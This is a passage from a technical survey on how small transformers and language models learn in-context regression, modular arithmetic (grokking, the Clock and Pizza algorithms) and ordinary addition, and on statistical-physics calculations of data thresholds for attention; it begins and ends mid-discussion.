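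Reddy did not test any language models. He points out that many of them use the same weights for embedding and unembedding, which could align the classifier with the labels from the start and remove the slow stage.

### How many tasks a transformer needs to see

In-context linear regression raises a similar question, because a model trained on a fixed set of tasks can memorise them instead of learning to solve new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on $M$ hidden vectors $w_1,\dots,w_M$, drawn once from a Gaussian distribution. Each prompt used one of these vectors and gave up to 16 examples of $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They compared the model's predictions with those of two exact formulas:

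$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i w_i}{\sum_i \pi_i},\quad \pi_i=\exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr),$$

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The memorising predictor averages the training vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt. This gives the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. Ridge regression, which is the best method for new tasks, estimates $w$ from the prompt alone.

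Suppose the only training tasks are $w=2$ and $w=-1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and a prompt from a new task with $w=1$ gives the example $x=1$, $y=1$. The memorising predictor estimates $w$ as 1.99, and ridge regression estimates it as 0.80. After four such examples, the ridge estimate is 0.94, but the memorising predictor's is 2.00 because the extra examples increase the probability it assigns to the wrong task, $w=2$.

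The main model had eight layers and worked on vectors with eight entries. With up to about 64 training tasks, its loss was close to the memoriser's, and it solved new tasks poorly. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks because the effect of further training reversed there. Training on more sequences per task made the model more like the memoriser below the threshold, but more like ridge regression above it, where memorising would still have given a lower training loss.

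A four-layer model had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also lowered it. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of entries doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors, which grows exponentially.

Raventós and colleagues interpret the threshold as a phase transition that would become perfectly sharp with infinitely many sequences per task. They inferred this from only a fourfold range of batch sizes and a doubling of training time. They leave open whether the result applies to language, where it is unclear what counts as a separate task.

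### In-context learning that fades

Longer training can undo in-context learning. Chan and colleagues had stopped after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, continued similar runs for up to 50 million steps. All their training sequences were bursty, so the model could always solve the task by copying from the prompt. Even so, in-context accuracy slowly declined after an initial rise, while in-weights accuracy gradually increased. The training loss kept falling, so the loss curve did not reveal the decline.

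Making the model deeper did not stop in-context learning from fading. More classes, a wider model or a Zipf exponent of 1 delayed or slowed the fading. Weight decay of the right strength stopped it for as long as the experiments ran, but the model then learned almost nothing in its weights. Weight decay on the feed-forward layers alone also reduced fading, while weight decay on the attention layers alone did not. This suggests that in-context learning fades partly because stored associations compete with it. Singh and colleagues propose that memorising eventually replaces in-context learning because softmax attention never selects one token perfectly, so copying always leaves a small error.

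To get closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the pictures with token embeddings from the four LLaMA models of 2023, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, grouped into 3,200 classes. In-context learning also faded on these data, and it faded sooner. The transformers trained on them were still small classifiers that had never seen text, and Singh and colleagues call the lack of experiments on large language models perhaps their most significant limitation. They suggest that the many rare words in text may delay fading beyond the usual length of training. A later study, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), found the same rise and decline in in-context learning, but its test of fading also used Omniglot pictures.

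The available evidence from language models shows no fading of in-context learning, but it doesn't test which answer a model would give if the prompt contradicted an association in its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss fell from earlier to later tokens in the context. In their models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, this fall grew sharply early in training and then stayed roughly constant.

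### Shared parts and competing parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer, attention-only transformer with 12,800 classes and two labelled pictures per prompt. The hybrid strategy that replaced it used the model's weights to identify the correct label for a picture, then searched the prompt for that label and copied it. The model was right 98.7 per cent of the time when the correct label stood next to the wrong picture, but barely beat chance when that label was missing from the prompt.

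The two strategies use almost the same second layer, but the first layer's heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, which left the rise and decline of in-context learning almost unchanged. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

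The shared second layer also helps in-context learning appear. On data with randomly reassigned labels, where only in-context learning works, a new model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given the second layer and output weights from a model that had ended with the hybrid strategy. Those weights might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with a model trained on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its weights still helped, but only if they came from a middle stage of training, between about 10 and 32 million sequences.

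A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and decline. It learns four vectors by gradient descent on

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L={}&\bigl(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2\\&+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2,\end{aligned}$$

where starred vectors are the targets and $\otimes$ forms all products of their entries. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the hybrid needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which represent the two uses of the first layer. The constant $\mu$ is an error that in-context learning cannot remove. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has 20, so $a$ grows first. Eventually $d$ catches up and $a$ returns to zero.

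If $\mu=0$, the faster strategy should last. To make copying from the prompt as accurate as possible, Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in the prompt and the question. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model. It also showed no decline in a 12-layer model, although even without this change it had not faded completely by the end of the 12-layer run. Text may be closer to this case, because a repeated word usually produces identical tokens, but Singh and colleagues did not test this by training on text.

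### Fading without competing circuits

Two later explanations do not rely on particular attention heads. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat a transformer's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. After $t$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights is

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}=\gamma\,t^{1-a}\,\Delta L(M)-C(M).$$

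$\Delta L$ is the memoriser's advantage in training loss. $C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data of each predictor. The penalty dominates early in training, so the model generalises. The loss advantage accumulates until the memoriser takes over, at

$$t^*=\left(\frac{C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

For $a=0.5$, doubling the penalty quadruples the time until the takeover. With three fitted parameters, the formula closely predicted the outputs of small transformers on regression, classification and estimating the contents of an urn. This fit does not show what mechanism the networks use, and none of the three tasks uses natural language.

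On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported may not be fixed, because memorising many tasks may take longer than anyone trains. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even at high task diversity. Raventós and colleagues had argued against this reading for regression. In their small model, with up to roughly 1,000 tasks, the training step at which predictions came closest to ridge regression grew with about the square root of the number of tasks. With more tasks, the predictions kept approaching ridge regression for all 2 million steps, much longer than that trend would predict.

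Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that generalising on new regression tasks is just an unfinished stage of memorising. They studied kernel regression, which combines fixed functions of the input and so cannot develop an induction head or any other circuit. It learns simple polynomials of the prompt first. For $n$ examples with $d$ entries each, variance $1/d$ per entry and training tasks that average to zero, the first useful prediction is

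$$\hat y\approx\frac{d}{n+d+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i\Bigr)\cdot x_{n+1}.$$

The sum is roughly $(n/d)\,w$, so this formula also works for new tasks. With 16 examples and eight entries, it gives 64 per cent of the correct answer on average. More complicated polynomials come later and pull predictions towards the training tasks.

These later terms depend on features of the task set that a Gaussian distribution lacks, such as skewness. Turnbull and Simon therefore predict that the number of tasks matters less than how closely their distribution resembles a Gaussian. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks and changed only the shape of the set. With ordinary random tasks, the models first generalised and then memorised. When they reduced the set's excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are, to 30 per cent of its original value, memorising began later. When they removed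 the excess kurtosis entirely, the model still generalised at the end of training, even though 256 tasks is far below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues.

Fading in regression therefore does not require competing circuits, although the weight exchanges directly show such competition in the classification model. Each explanation may be right for its own task. Turnbull and Simon leave natural language to future work, and their test would be hard to repeat on it because the test requires control over the exact distribution of tasks.

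## Modular addition, delayed generalisation and arithmetic in large models

Small transformers drifted from a general strategy towards memorising in the studies of fading, but they can do the reverse when they learn arithmetic. They first memorise the training examples and, long afterwards, begin to solve examples they have never seen. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this delayed generalisation in *Grokking* and named it grokking.

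The experiments used operation tables, mostly in modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. A two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights trained on a random part of a table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the model could learn about it only from the equations. When trained on half the table for division modulo 97, the model answered nearly all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

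Smaller training sets lengthen the delay. When the model trained on 25 to 30 per cent of a table for combining permutations, each percentage point of data removed raised the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, cutting the data from 30 to 25 per cent makes the model take five to eight times as long to generalise. With much more data, training and test accuracy rise almost together.

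### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the general solution from the weights of a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and each step used all of these training pairs. It soon fitted them, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

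The trained network treats addition as rotation. Its embedding places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is a frequency that sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two numbers:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

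Finally, the output weights score each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc=\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At $k=14$, a frequency that the network used, 50 is at 70.1°, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940, and 80 is at −31.9°, with cosine 0.849 and sine −0.528. The two identities give a cosine of 0.79 and a sine of 0.62 for the sum, which is the point at 38.2°. The number 17 is also at that point, so it gets the highest possible score of 1.

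But 9 and 25 sit only 3.2° away and score 0.998. The network resolves such near ties by adding the scores from five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Answer | Score with $k=14$ | Total over five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 16 or 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

No wrong answer totals more than 1 and 33 do, so the margin grows from 0.002 to about 2.4.

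Several measurements support this reading of the weights. A sum of these five cosine waves explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explain more than 85 per cent of the activity. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions that carry those frequencies into the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly.

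### Three phases behind one jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, so they could look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints, and they defined two progress measures to do this. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, and it measures how well the general solution works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the trigonometric algorithm.

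| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general solution therefore forms gradually over 8,000 epochs, but this progress is not visible in the training or test loss. The test loss drops suddenly during cleanup, when the network removes its memorised answers. Gopalani and Hu found similar hidden progress on a task with nothing to memorise, so memorisation cannot be the only reason progress is hidden. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to this task and cannot predict when the drop will occur.

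They attribute the later phases to weight decay. Both solutions fit the training data, but the trigonometric one uses smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. Grokking took much longer with weaker weight decay, and their networks did not grok without regularisation.

However, the model of Power and colleagues that took nearly a million steps to generalise on modular division was trained without weight decay, so weight decay strongly influences grokking but is not required for it. Power and colleagues calculated each step from a random batch of examples, whereas Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set. The noise from random batches may have favoured the general solution.

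Barez and colleagues describe an explanation of grokking in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising circuit, and the two differ in efficiency under weight decay. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Below some amount of data, memorising should therefore be more efficient. This explanation predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorising if it continued training on a small enough dataset, and experiments confirmed it.

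In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) relate grokking to the size of a network's weights, without identifying circuits. A network can fit its training data at almost any sufficiently large weight size, but it generalises only within a narrower range. If training starts above that range, the network fits the data quickly but generalises only after its weights slowly shrink into the range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables.

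Grokking does not require a neural network. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. A delayed jump in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a circuit like the one in Nanda and colleagues' network has formed.

### The Pizza algorithm

Networks that reach perfect accuracy on modular addition can compute it in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. A standard model used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. When they fixed the attention pattern so it no longer depended on the input, the model learned a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

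The Clock algorithm has to multiply a function of one number by a function of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies content by weights that depend on the tokens. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 50 and 80 in the earlier example, the midpoint lies at 19.1°, half the angle of the answer. A feed-forward layer can approximately double this angle to get the answer by using absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

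The midpoint method leaves a trace in the output. The score becomes

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c),$$

so it depends on how far apart the two numbers lie. For 50 and 80, the extra factor is 0.63. For two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre and the score contains no information. The model compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of the fixed-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

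Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. Models with little learned attention used the Pizza algorithm, and those with more used the Clock. Wider models needed a larger share of learned attention to use the Clock. The researchers call the change between algorithms a phase transition, but they also found signs of networks that combine both, and they did not test whether the boundary sharpens as the system grows.

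Most of their models fitted neither description neatly. Among the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34 per cent had embeddings that formed clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the others to future work. A small transformer can therefore learn the Clock, but it does not always do so when it learns modular addition.

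### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models use circles for ordinary addition, even though they learn it as a by-product of predicting text. They studied GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of them correctly, respectively.

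Inside these models, the vector for a number $a$ is approximately

$$h_a\approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^\top,\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100,$$

where the cosine and sine appear once for each of the four periods $T$ and $C$ is a fitted matrix. A line and a circle together make a helix. The periods match the decimal system, and the circle with period 10 records the last digit. Ordinary sums also do not wrap around. Since all four periods divide 100, the circles give 45 and 145 the same position, and only the linear part separates them.

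To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's actual vector for the right number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

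Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use a form of the Clock algorithm. Their evidence that the models represent numbers as helices is stronger than their evidence for how the models add them, because they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, where the trigonometric identities would have to appear. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. For multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, a generic compression of the vectors worked better than the helix, so the models probably also store other information about numbers.

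### Rules of thumb for sums

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table. Single neurons in the feed-forward layers respond to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and many of them raise the scores of matching answers. Each heuristic helps a little, and together they usually identify the right answer.

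In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. Disabling all neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Disabling neurons from several rules that apply to the same sum lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that do not apply to it.

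In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model of undisclosed size, computes 36 + 59. They trained more interpretable units, called features, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, and followed how these features affected one another. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, changing only the last digit. Suppressing those for the final 9 produced 91, which this two-path account does not predict.

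The features that combine two last digits act like entries in a small addition table. A model would need them because a single neuron that adds a separate contribution from each number cannot detect every sum equal to 5 and nothing else. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the others. The one-layer network has the same limitation and overcomes it by multiplying sines and cosines.

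All three studies of language models found that attention brings the two numbers together and feed-forward layers do most of the calculation, with separate information about remainders and magnitude. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as part of a circle with period 10. The studies disagree about whether trigonometry accounts for the whole calculation. Nikankin and colleagues consider it only part of the mechanism, and the Anthropic researchers found features, such as one for numbers beginning with 9, that trigonometric functions do not describe well.

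Tokenisation also limits how widely these results apply. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 represent a number such as 226 as one token, while models that split numbers into digits need further steps to combine the digits.

The small model's circular representation therefore carries over to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, but its exact algorithm does not. It is less clear whether its abrupt learning carries over. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that the heuristics accumulated steadily. They saw no sign that the model had used another mechanism for arithmetic earlier. But step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint they found with good arithmetic, so they would have missed a sudden improvement before then.

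### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Grokking is a delay between success on the training examples and success on new examples of the same kind. This delay is hard to define in pretraining, because a language model trains on most of its text about once. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues' network had trained on every training pair about 10,000 times by the time it generalised. In a single pass, each batch is new when the model predicts it, so the training loss is effectively a test loss, and a general solution that arrived suddenly would lower both at once. Nanda and colleagues found that both losses dropped sharply together in their small model when it had enough training pairs.

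Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. They counted a text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned ten checkpoints to follow instructions and tested them on mathematics, code and question answering. Different groups of texts reached a low loss at different times, and accuracy on related test questions rose later, with no single jump overall. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned late. They call this local grokking.

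After the loss on a text had settled, its route through the model kept changing, and similar texts came to share more of their route. This internal change is real, although the loss does not show it. The evidence for grokking itself is weaker, because Li and colleagues sorted the test questions by the step at which the model began to answer them consistently, which partly builds in a steep rise within each group. A low loss does not establish memorisation either, since, as they note, the loss can become low on texts the model has not yet seen.

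Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining, and that the study had no held-out examples to compare with the training text. They built such a comparison for grammar, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. The model had to give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each pair, they searched the training text for the shortest phrase that contains the contrast, such as "the cats sleep" against "the cats sleeps". They counted the pair as exposed if the phrase occurred there word for word, and as unexposed otherwise.

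Models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters were trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens. In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80 per cent on exposed pairs earlier than on unexposed pairs for five grammatical patterns, while a sixth showed no delay. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced delays as long, so group size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

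It could still be a difference in difficulty. Phrases that occur in the training text are likely to contain more common words, and random splits do not control for this. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have solved some of these pairs before it saw the phrase. A model that has never seen a particular phrase may also have seen the same rule in thousands of others, whereas a network learning modular addition can learn the rule only from its training pairs. The upper limits on the delays range from hundreds of steps to the length of the run, far below the thousandfold delay on modular division.

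The original kind of grokking would be easier to look for in a language model that makes many passes over a fixed text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such prolonged training could bring about grokking as developers run out of high-quality human text. This conjecture is based on small arithmetic tasks. The pretraining experiments on OLMoE and on grammar do not test it, because neither relied on repeating the same data many times.

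## Thresholds in the amount of training data

Power and colleagues found that smaller training sets delay generalisation, and Raventós and colleagues found that the number of training tasks determines which strategy a regression model learns. Both results came from training many networks. For a few one-layer attention models, theorists can calculate the amount of data at which the best solution changes from one mechanism to another. The calculation gives the weights with the lowest loss for a given amount of data, but does not describe how the weights change during training.

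### Letting data and dimension grow together

Suppose the only trainable part of an attention head is a vector $k$ with $d$ entries, and a hidden vector $k^*$, also with $d$ entries, generated the data. Training cannot determine $k$ from far fewer than $d$ examples, while the random details of the training set stop mattering when there are far more. Many of the interesting changes happen in between, so theorists let the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ both go to infinity with the ratio $\alpha=n/d$ fixed. If $d$ is 1,000, a ratio of 1.5 means 1,500 examples.

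In this limit, a few order parameters can replace the weights. A typical one is the overlap

$$m=\frac{k\cdot k^*}{d}.$$

If the entries have mean zero and variance one, $m$ is close to 1 when the two vectors are equal. For two unrelated vectors, it is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, which is 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$ and 0.003 for $d=100{,}000$. As $d$ grows, random variation therefore disappears and the overlaps converge to definite values. The test error depends on the weights only through these overlaps.

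The overlaps obey a closed set of equations in which each depends on the others. Theorists solve them by starting from a guess and recomputing the overlaps until they stop changing. Different guesses can lead to different solutions, and each solution describes weights at which the gradient of the training loss is zero. The solution with the lowest training loss, including any penalty for large weights, is the global minimum. As $\alpha$ increases, a different solution may become the global minimum, which makes the overlaps jump, or the current solution may become unstable and change continuously.

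One way to derive such equations is the replica method, which Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, apply to a model with several heads. They give each set of weights $K$ a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\mathcal L(K)}$, where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss. They then need the average of $\ln Z$ over all possible training sets, where $Z$ is the total of $e^{-\beta\mathcal L}$ over all weights. The average of a logarithm is hard to compute, so they use the identity

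$$\mathbb E[\ln Z]=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\mathbb E[Z^r]-1}{r}.$$

For a whole number $r$, the power $Z^r$ describes $r$ copies of the network, called replicas, that share one training set. The average of $Z^r$ is much easier to calculate. Physicists find a formula for this average at whole numbers $r$ and then extend it to $r=0$, a step that has no general proof.

The method also assumes replica symmetry, which means that any two copies resemble each other to the same degree. Roughly, the good solutions form one group. If they formed many separate groups, some pairs of copies would be much more alike than others, and the predicted thresholds could be wrong. Catteau and colleagues report that mathematicians have proved replica-symmetric formulas for convex losses, which have no separate valleys, and for some non-convex losses under extra conditions. Their attention model's loss is not convex,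 so replica symmetry remains an assumption there.

Cui and colleagues instead derive similar equations from an algorithm that estimates the weights by passing messages between variables. They assume that this algorithm converges, which they expect could be proved with considerable work. The thresholds in both studies are therefore precise predictions rather than theorems, though simulations with $d$ between 1,000 and 6,000 support them.

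### From position to meaning

Cui and colleagues study the smallest possible sentences, with two tokens $x_1$ and $x_2$ made of random Gaussian numbers. The correct output at each position is a mixture of the two tokens, with weights given by the matrix

$$T=(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(u^*_iu^*_j\bigr)+\omega\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad u^*_i=\frac{x_i\cdot q^*}{\sqrt d}.$$

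The softmax part is called semantic because it depends on what the tokens contain, through a hidden vector $q^*$. The fixed matrix is positional because it puts 60 per cent of the weight on a position's own token, whatever the tokens are. The number $\omega$ sets the mixture of the two and is 0.3 in the main example.

The model computes its scores in the same way from a trainable vector $q$, but it first adds a fixed position vector to each token, all ones for the first token and all minus ones for the second. If $q$ points along the first position vector, $u_1$ is near some number $a$ and $u_2$ is near $-a$. Each token then scores about $a^2$ with itself and $-a^2$ with the other token, and $a^2\approx0.2$ reproduces the 60 per cent. This solution also reproduces part of the semantic term, because semantic attention, too, gives more weight to a token's own position on average. A token's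 semantic score with itself is a square and cannot be negative, whereas its score with the other token is negative half the time.

The equations have two relevant solutions: a positional one, in which $q$ overlaps only with the position vector, and a semantic one, in which it overlaps only with $q^*$. The positional solution has the lower training loss when the number of examples per dimension is below a threshold $\alpha_c$, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. The overlaps of the lowest-loss solution therefore jump at $\alpha_c$, as in a first-order transition. The semantic solution probably needs more data because training has to estimate all $d$ entries of $q^*$ from examples, whereas the position vectors are built into the model. The threshold rises with $\omega$ because a larger $\omega$ makes the semantic part weaker and therefore harder to detect.

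Cui and colleagues compared attention with a linear model that ignores content and has four adjustable mixing weights, to see what attention gains from using meaning. In the main example, the linear model had lower test error whenever attention used the positional solution. In every setting they tried, attention needed at least $\alpha_c$ examples per dimension to beat the linear model, and sometimes more.

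The simulations used gradient descent with $d=1{,}000$ and agreed well with the predicted overlaps, but each run started close to the solution it was meant to reach. For the semantic solution, this means starting from $q^*$, which nobody would know in practice. From random starting weights, gradient descent could reach either solution or get stuck in a different one. The threshold is therefore the amount of data at which relying on meaning becomes the better strategy, but a network trained on that amount may still rely on position.

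### Two thresholds for copying under linear attention

In the copying model of Lavie and colleagues, the type of attention affects the type of transition. Each sequence has $L=25$ tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of $V=5$. The model must output the preceding token at every position except the first, where it must output the last token of the sequence. They let the width of the network go to infinity, using 10,000 in experiments, and measure the amount of data by the number of sequences $n$.

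They do not use replicas. They begin with random Gaussian weights and calculate how probable each attention pattern is once the training data are known, adding up all the weights that produce it. The probability of an attention matrix $G$ is proportional to $e^{-S(G)}$, so $S$ plays the role of an energy. They then restrict attention to a mixture of two patterns,

$$G=c_1\frac{U}{L}+c_G\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L},$$

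where $U$ contains only ones and $G^*$ has a one wherever a position attends to its predecessor. The order parameters $c_1$ and $c_G$ measure uniform attention and copying.

For linear attention, the energy near zero shows where each pattern starts to pay. With long sequences, weight scales of one and a weak coupling between the patterns left out, their formula reduces to

$$S\approx\frac{\chi}{2}\left[\left(V^2-\frac{n^2}{s^2V^2}\right)c_1^2+\left(L^2-\frac{n^2}{s^2LV}\right)c_G^2\right].$$

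Here $s$ is the assumed noise in the answers after rescaling, and $\chi$ is a large constant that makes the distribution sharper. $V^2$ and $L^2$ represent the penalty for the weights each pattern requires. The $n^2$ terms represent the improvement in fit, which grows with the amount of data. Uniform attention becomes worthwhile when $n$ exceeds $sV^2$, and copying becomes worthwhile near $sL^{3/2}V^{1/2}$. For 25 tokens and a vocabulary of five, the full formulas give thresholds of 23 and 322 sequences, respectively.

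Without attention, the output is zero and the squared error per token is 1. Uniform attention outputs the frequency of each token in the sequence, which lowers the error to about 0.77, ignoring the penalty on the weights. Perfect copying would lower it to zero.

Uniform attention appears through a second-order transition, with $c_1$ growing continuously from zero. Copying then replaces it through a crossover. The energy stays the same if $c_1$ and $c_G$ both change sign, because the output weights can change sign too. A nonzero $c_1$ breaks this symmetry. The weak coupling then tilts the energy in the direction of $c_G$, so copying grows smoothly without a second transition. In trained networks, uniform attention declined and copying rose when the training set exceeded about 400 sequences.

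Lavie and colleagues give two different numbers for the onset of uniform attention. Their formula yields 23 sequences when both weight scales are one and $s$ = 30/25 = 1.2, and the same values reproduce their figure of 322 for copying. When describing their experiments, however, they place the transition at about 100 sequences. The lower number is the onset, as they report in an appendix that the attention pattern departs from zero at roughly 20 sequences. They used a dataset of 100 sequences to illustrate uniform attention after the transition, and they seem to have given that size for the transition itself. In this range they trained networks on only 20, 60 and 100 sequences, which is too few sizes to locate the onset precisely.

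### One jump under softmax attention

Softmax attention weights always sum to one, so a head that has learned nothing already attends uniformly. Only copying remains to be learned. It depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the score of the preceding token and the score of every other token. If $a$ measures copying, with 0 for uniform attention and $\sqrt L$ for perfect copying, the energy is approximately

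$$S\approx\frac{\chi L}{2}\left[\Delta^2-\frac{n}{sL}\,\frac{V-1}{V}\,\frac{(a+1/\sqrt L)^2}{a^2+1+sLV/n}\right],\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{1+\sqrt L\,a}{1-a/\sqrt L}.$$

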